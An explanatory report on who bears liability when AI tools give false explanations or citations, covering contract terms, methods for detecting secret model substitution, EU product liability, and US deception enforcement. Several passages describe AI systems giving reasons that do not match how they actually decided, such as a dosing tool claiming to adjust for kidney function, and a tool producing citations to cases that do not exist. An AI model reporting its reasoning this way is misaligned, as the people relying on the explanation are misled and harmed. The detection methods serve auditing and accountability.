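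In a case the High Court in London ruled on in June 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had taken the research from his client, who had used AI tools. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, whether they used AI themselves or relied on somebody who did. It also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure this, and warned that penalties could extend to contempt of court.

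The lawyers owed the court a duty to check the citations because they filed the brief. OpenAI had not filed anything, didn't know about the case and couldn't withdraw the false citations, so it did not share that duty, even if ChatGPT's 2023 warning that it could produce inaccurate information showed that OpenAI knew about the fault. The lawyers would have owed the same duty without the warning, which only made it harder for them to plead ignorance. A lawyer's duty to check does not excuse a developer from testing its model and describing it honestly.

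This rule is fair to lawyers because they can look up a case in a database within minutes, read it and delete the citation if it is wrong. A recruiter can't look up the real reason for D's score in a database, so they couldn't follow the same warning if it appeared on their screen.

### What users do owe

Users still have some duties that require no knowledge of how a model works.

End users should use the tool for its stated purpose. If a tool was built to screen applicants and a recruiter uses it to decide which employees to dismiss, the recruiter is using it for something B never tested. This duty depends on B and C stating the purpose where the recruiter will see it.

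Users also shouldn't present the tool's reasons as their own knowledge. If the recruiter writes "I found that D had too little experience leading a team" after reading only the tool's output, D and the recruiter's manager will believe a person assessed the application. Writing "The software gave this reason, and I have not checked it" takes no longer, and the next reader then knows what still needs checking.

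Finally, end users should report errors they notice. A recruiter who sees three strong applicants with employment gaps get low scores in one week should tell C, and C should tell B. The recruiter doesn't need to diagnose the fault. C has to provide a simple way to report errors and somebody to read the reports. For members of the public, reporting is more of a favour than a duty, since they may not know that an answer was wrong until much later.

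### When the user takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control, much as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers. A duty to check can easily put end users in this position. C could give its recruiter 2.4 minutes per application, discourage disagreement with the score, and then blame the recruiter for rejecting D.

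This is a good reason to make the duty depend on the four conditions, and to expect the company relying on the check to show that it met them. C could record how long recruiters spend on each application and what happens to recruiters who overrule the tool. If recruiters almost never overrule it, C should find out whether the tool is that good or the review is a formality.

Users who often disagree with advice aren't necessarily checking it well either. In the used-car experiment, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. If they had always followed the advice, they would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was using its own judgement.

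C can better check whether recruiters catch scoring errors by adding 20 test applications with known errors to their queue, after telling them that it does this from time to time. If they catch only four, C shouldn't rely on their review to protect applicants. It should give them more time, show them better evidence or stop using the tool to reject people.

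## Contracts and liability when an explanation is false

C's recruiters can't discover the real reason for D's score by reading the application, so C needs facts from B, and B needs facts from A. Some of these facts will come through the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires between A and B. A buyer gets the rest only if its contract promises them. American hospitals will soon depend on contracts even more, because vendors will no longer have to provide the 31 source attributes.

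### Six terms to ask for

| Term | Purpose | Who is likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that the buyer may repeat to its own customers | C can tell D about a limitation that A disclosed to B | A, to protect trade secrets |
| Test results for the version in use | An old result for the base model can't pass for a result about the tool | B, which has to pay for a new test after each change |
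| Notice of changes to the model, its compression or its settings | The buyer can retest before the change takes effect | A and hosting companies, which want to update freely |
| Access for testing | B can repeat A's tests, and C can rescore an edited application | A, which fears copying; B, which may fear what C finds |
| Correction of false statements | Everyone who received the statement learns that it was wrong | B and C, because a correction may invite claims |
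| Retention of records | Somebody can still establish which version scored D, and why | C, because of privacy and storage costs |

Companies are most likely to forget the contract term on corrections. By the time B finds out that its product sheet was wrong, C may already have repeated the error in letters to hundreds of applicants. C can correct those letters only if it kept a list of who received them.

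For the screening tool, several of these terms fit into a short clause:

> B tested the written reasons in version 2.1 on 12 June, using the method in Schedule 2. B will give C 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its compression or its settings, and will repeat the test before the change takes effect. If B learns that a statement about the reasons was false, it will send C a correction within five working days.

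C should also have the right to stop paying and end the contract if B breaks these promises. A right to sue may be worth little if the contract caps B's liability at a few months' fees.

### The firm in the middle

*AI and accountability* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls a company that builds on another company's model the "squeezed middle". Its customers want firm promises, but it may be unable to get equivalent promises, or even enough information, from its supplier.

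Suppose C asks B to guarantee that nothing in A's training data taught the model to penalise employment gaps, and A won't reveal the data. If B signs, it guarantees a claim it can't check. If B refuses, C may choose a competitor that signs without checking.

B can offer C something more useful than that guarantee. It can test the finished tool for a penalty without seeing A's data, and promise that the results are correct. In the contract, it can list what A refused to disclose, promise to pass on anything A reveals later, and let C leave without a fee if A changes the model. C then knows what risks it is taking. But B can't use this list to avoid a legal duty. If B needs a fact from A to write correct instructions and A won't provide it, B should use another supplier.

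### Has the supplier changed the model?

A promise to give notice is easier to enforce if the buyer can detect a change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for secretly serving a different model from the one advertised. A supplier can save money by replacing a large model with a smaller or heavily compressed one.

The cheapest check looks for any change at all. In Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer their models. They asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They then compared the averages for 24 requests with those for the next 24:

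S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities before and after, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average went from −0.5 to −2.0 and another's went from −1.6 to −0.7, S would be (1.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.2. The researchers suspected a change when S was above 1 and also far above that endpoint's usual level.

Over more than four months, researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. A customer whose contract required notice of changes could have insisted on an answer.

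A year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return these probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies, and reports running it on 131 endpoints.

An alarm doesn't show what changed, and it may have a harmless cause such as new hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found that the same model can be much more stable at one host than at another. After an alarm, B should repeat its test of the written reasons, which is slower but measures what C needs to know.

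These checks compare a model with its own past, so they can't catch a supplier that has sent some requests to a cheaper model from the start. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this.

1. Send 200 prompts and collect the replies.
2. Run the advertised model locally to measure how surprising it finds each reply.
3. Adjust for differences that affect the whole batch, since an honest host may use unusual settings.
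4. Count the replies that still stand out by more than three standard deviations, and compare the count with what honest settings produce.

The requests cost less than $0.16. The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a supplier diverted a tenth of requests to a substitute model, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Results could depend on who hosted the substitute. In one pair of setups, the test caught the advertised model's previous release 69% of the time at one host and almost never at another. The test requires the advertised model's weights, so B can't use it if A keeps them secret.

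Fingerprinting compares a model's replies to selected questions with a library of replies from known models, so it doesn't need the weights. But *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that fingerprinting fails to detect compressed copies. That is a serious gap for B, since one compressed copy of a 14-billion-parameter model lost almost half its score for giving faithful reasons.

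Secure hardware could one day prove which model produced a reply, but only if suppliers adopt it.

### An audit of resold models

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. In late 2025 they tested three of them, each selling the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints.

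In 11 of the 24, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. Two services sold a model as "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

The researchers tested the fingerprinting on six endpoints they built, three honest and three not. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. But in four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Substituting such a model probably wouldn't save money, so some of these matches may be mistakes.

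The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash matters more for contracts. On medical exam questions, its accuracy was 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three resellers, although the fingerprints matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. A contract that names only the model would permit this, so contracts should also specify the settings. Higher prices did not guarantee better accuracy.

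These figures shouldn't be applied to licensed suppliers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four have since closed. Zhang and colleagues recommend buying directly from the developer where possible. Otherwise, they advise buyers to fingerprint the model, compare its replies statistically with the official ones, run a benchmark in at least three sessions and check that the seller is a registered company.

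### When a false reason injures somebody

A contract helps only the companies that signed it. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation from companies they have no contract with, without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, though one that is substantially modified after that date can count as new.

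The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Suppose a medical firm fine-tunes A's model to recommend drug doses. The tool displays the explanation "adjusted the dose for kidney function" to a doctor, but because of the fine-tuning, kidney results no longer affect its recommendations. The doctor relies on the explanation, and the patient is injured.

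The patient can claim from the medical firm, as the manufacturer. A is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the tool defective, and the patient can then claim the full amount from either company. A has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the firm's design of the tool. If a hospital substantially modified the tool outside the firm's control and put it into service, the hospital would count as a manufacturer too, unless it proved that the defect lay in a part it hadn't affected.

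A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, including its instructions. The firm's claim that the tool adjusts doses therefore counts against the firm, and a warning that "AI can make mistakes" can't make an unsafe tool safe.

The firm might argue that the sentence about kidney function is only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The EU Court of Justice drew a similar distinction under the old rules in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The dosing tool is different because it is software meant to calculate a safe dose, and the dose itself was wrong. A tool that only displayed advice from a textbook would be a harder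 case.

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the tool broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
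- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The firm can rebut these presumptions, which gives it good reason to test its explanations and keep the results. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. That defence would probably fail here, since the firm could have changed the kidney results in a test record and seen that the dose stayed the same.

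Contracts can't limit what the companies owe the patient (Product Law Perspective, 2026), but they can affect who bears the cost. For instance, the manufacturer of a finished product can agree not to recover compensation from a small company that supplied defective software. People generally have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and no more than ten years from the product's sale. Makers of medical tools should therefore keep their test records for at least ten years.

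### Why the directive doesn't help D

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Pure economic loss and discrimination don't create liability under it by themselves. A false reason for refusing somebody a job or a loan usually causes only these two kinds of harm, so D has no claim under the directive, even if the tool was clearly faulty.

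D might have a claim if the rejection caused a diagnosed depression, and could then also seek income lost through the illness. But D would have to show that the tool lacked the safety that the public can expect, and that test is a poor fit for a bad hiring decision. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but A&O Shearman reported in February 2025 that the Commission had shelved it.

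### What Pieces told hospitals

American authorities can act against false statements about AI under ordinary consumer law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

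The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major hospitals were using the product. The state relied on its general ban on "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices", which Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) compares to the laws of many other states.

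Pieces settled in September 2024. It paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and, according to Healthcare Dive, stood by its error rate. It agreed to stricter requirements for its future marketing, including disclosure requirements. No court decided whether the figures were false, so the case shows that a state may challenge such figures but not that it can prove them false.

Claims of very low error rates are hard to support. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs contain a severe error, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs without finding one. It would also have to define "severe" before it started checking, because a narrow definition can make almost any rate look low.

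The same law could apply to statements about explanations. If B advertised that its tool "always shows the real reason for a score", a state could ask for the tests behind that claim.

### What the Federal Trade Commission is doing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban across the United States. It generally treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they had deceived customers about "Active Listening", an AI marketing service.

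The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. The subpoenas mostly concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, but *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that they also cover marketing materials. The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands are not findings that either company misled its customers.

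In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the concern is with changes companies don't disclose. If a state law led B to retrain its tool to stop penalising employment gaps, B could reduce this risk by telling C.

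Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. This objection applies more strongly to judging which outputs are accurate than to checking whether a company disclosed a change. An FTC official can't easily establish what D's score should have been, but can read B's product sheet to see whether it mentions the retraining.

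### A true statement that became misleading

A's faithfulness result was true of its base model but no longer held after B's fine-tuning. B's product sheet still said the underlying model had passed, and C repeated this to D along with the false reason about leadership experience. Suppose D then paid €900 for a leadership course that would barely have changed the score.

| Law | Who may be liable to whom | What D can get |
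|---|---|---|
| Contract | B to C, if B made a promise about the tool itself | Nothing |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody | Nothing |
| US deception law | B to a state or the FTC, for misleading C | Usually nothing |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | B to the authorities, for incorrect instructions | An explanation from C |
| GDPR | C to D | A correct explanation, and perhaps the €900 |
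| Discrimination law | C to D; in the US, perhaps B as C's agent | Compensation, if the penalty for gaps was unlawful |

A is probably not liable to anyone, provided that its document named the version it tested and it kept its promises to B. If A learns that B is quoting the result without the date, A should ask B to stop, and their contract should give A the right to insist.

C's claim against B is weaker than it looks because B's sentence is literally true. Many business contracts also exclude reliance on sales material. The clause about version 2.1 would protect C much better because it covers the tool C uses. Even then, a cap could limit what C recovers. If C had to review 1,200 rejected applications again, at ten minutes each and €30 an hour, the work would cost €6,000. With a cap of €4,000, C would bear the remaining €2,000, and D would receive none of B's payment.

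Deception law suits the facts better, since it covers half-truths as well as false statements. But it mainly protects customers, and D bought nothing. Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on deception, so D can't sue under it.

D's best claim in Europe is against C, under the GDPR. If the score effectively decided the outcome, C had to tell D, when asked, what procedure it actually applied, and it described a different one. The GDPR allows compensation for losses that a breach causes, though the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach alone isn't enough. D would need the receipt for the course and evidence that D paid for it because of C's letter. C could avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult because it copied the reason without checking it. C is responsible for what it tells D, as Air Canada was for what its chatbot said, but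 it can then try to recover any compensation it pays from B.

In most of the United States, D has no comparable right. Discrimination law might help if, for example, the penalty for gaps fell mainly on women who had taken time off to raise children. The Supreme Court held in Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing (2000) that a jury may infer discrimination partly from the falsity of an employer's stated reason. But American courts often accept a reason that the employer honestly believed, and C believed what it read on the screen, so C benefits from not checking. If D's gap had nothing to do with a protected characteristic, such as two years spent on a business that failed, D would probably have no claim against anyone for the false reason or for the €900.
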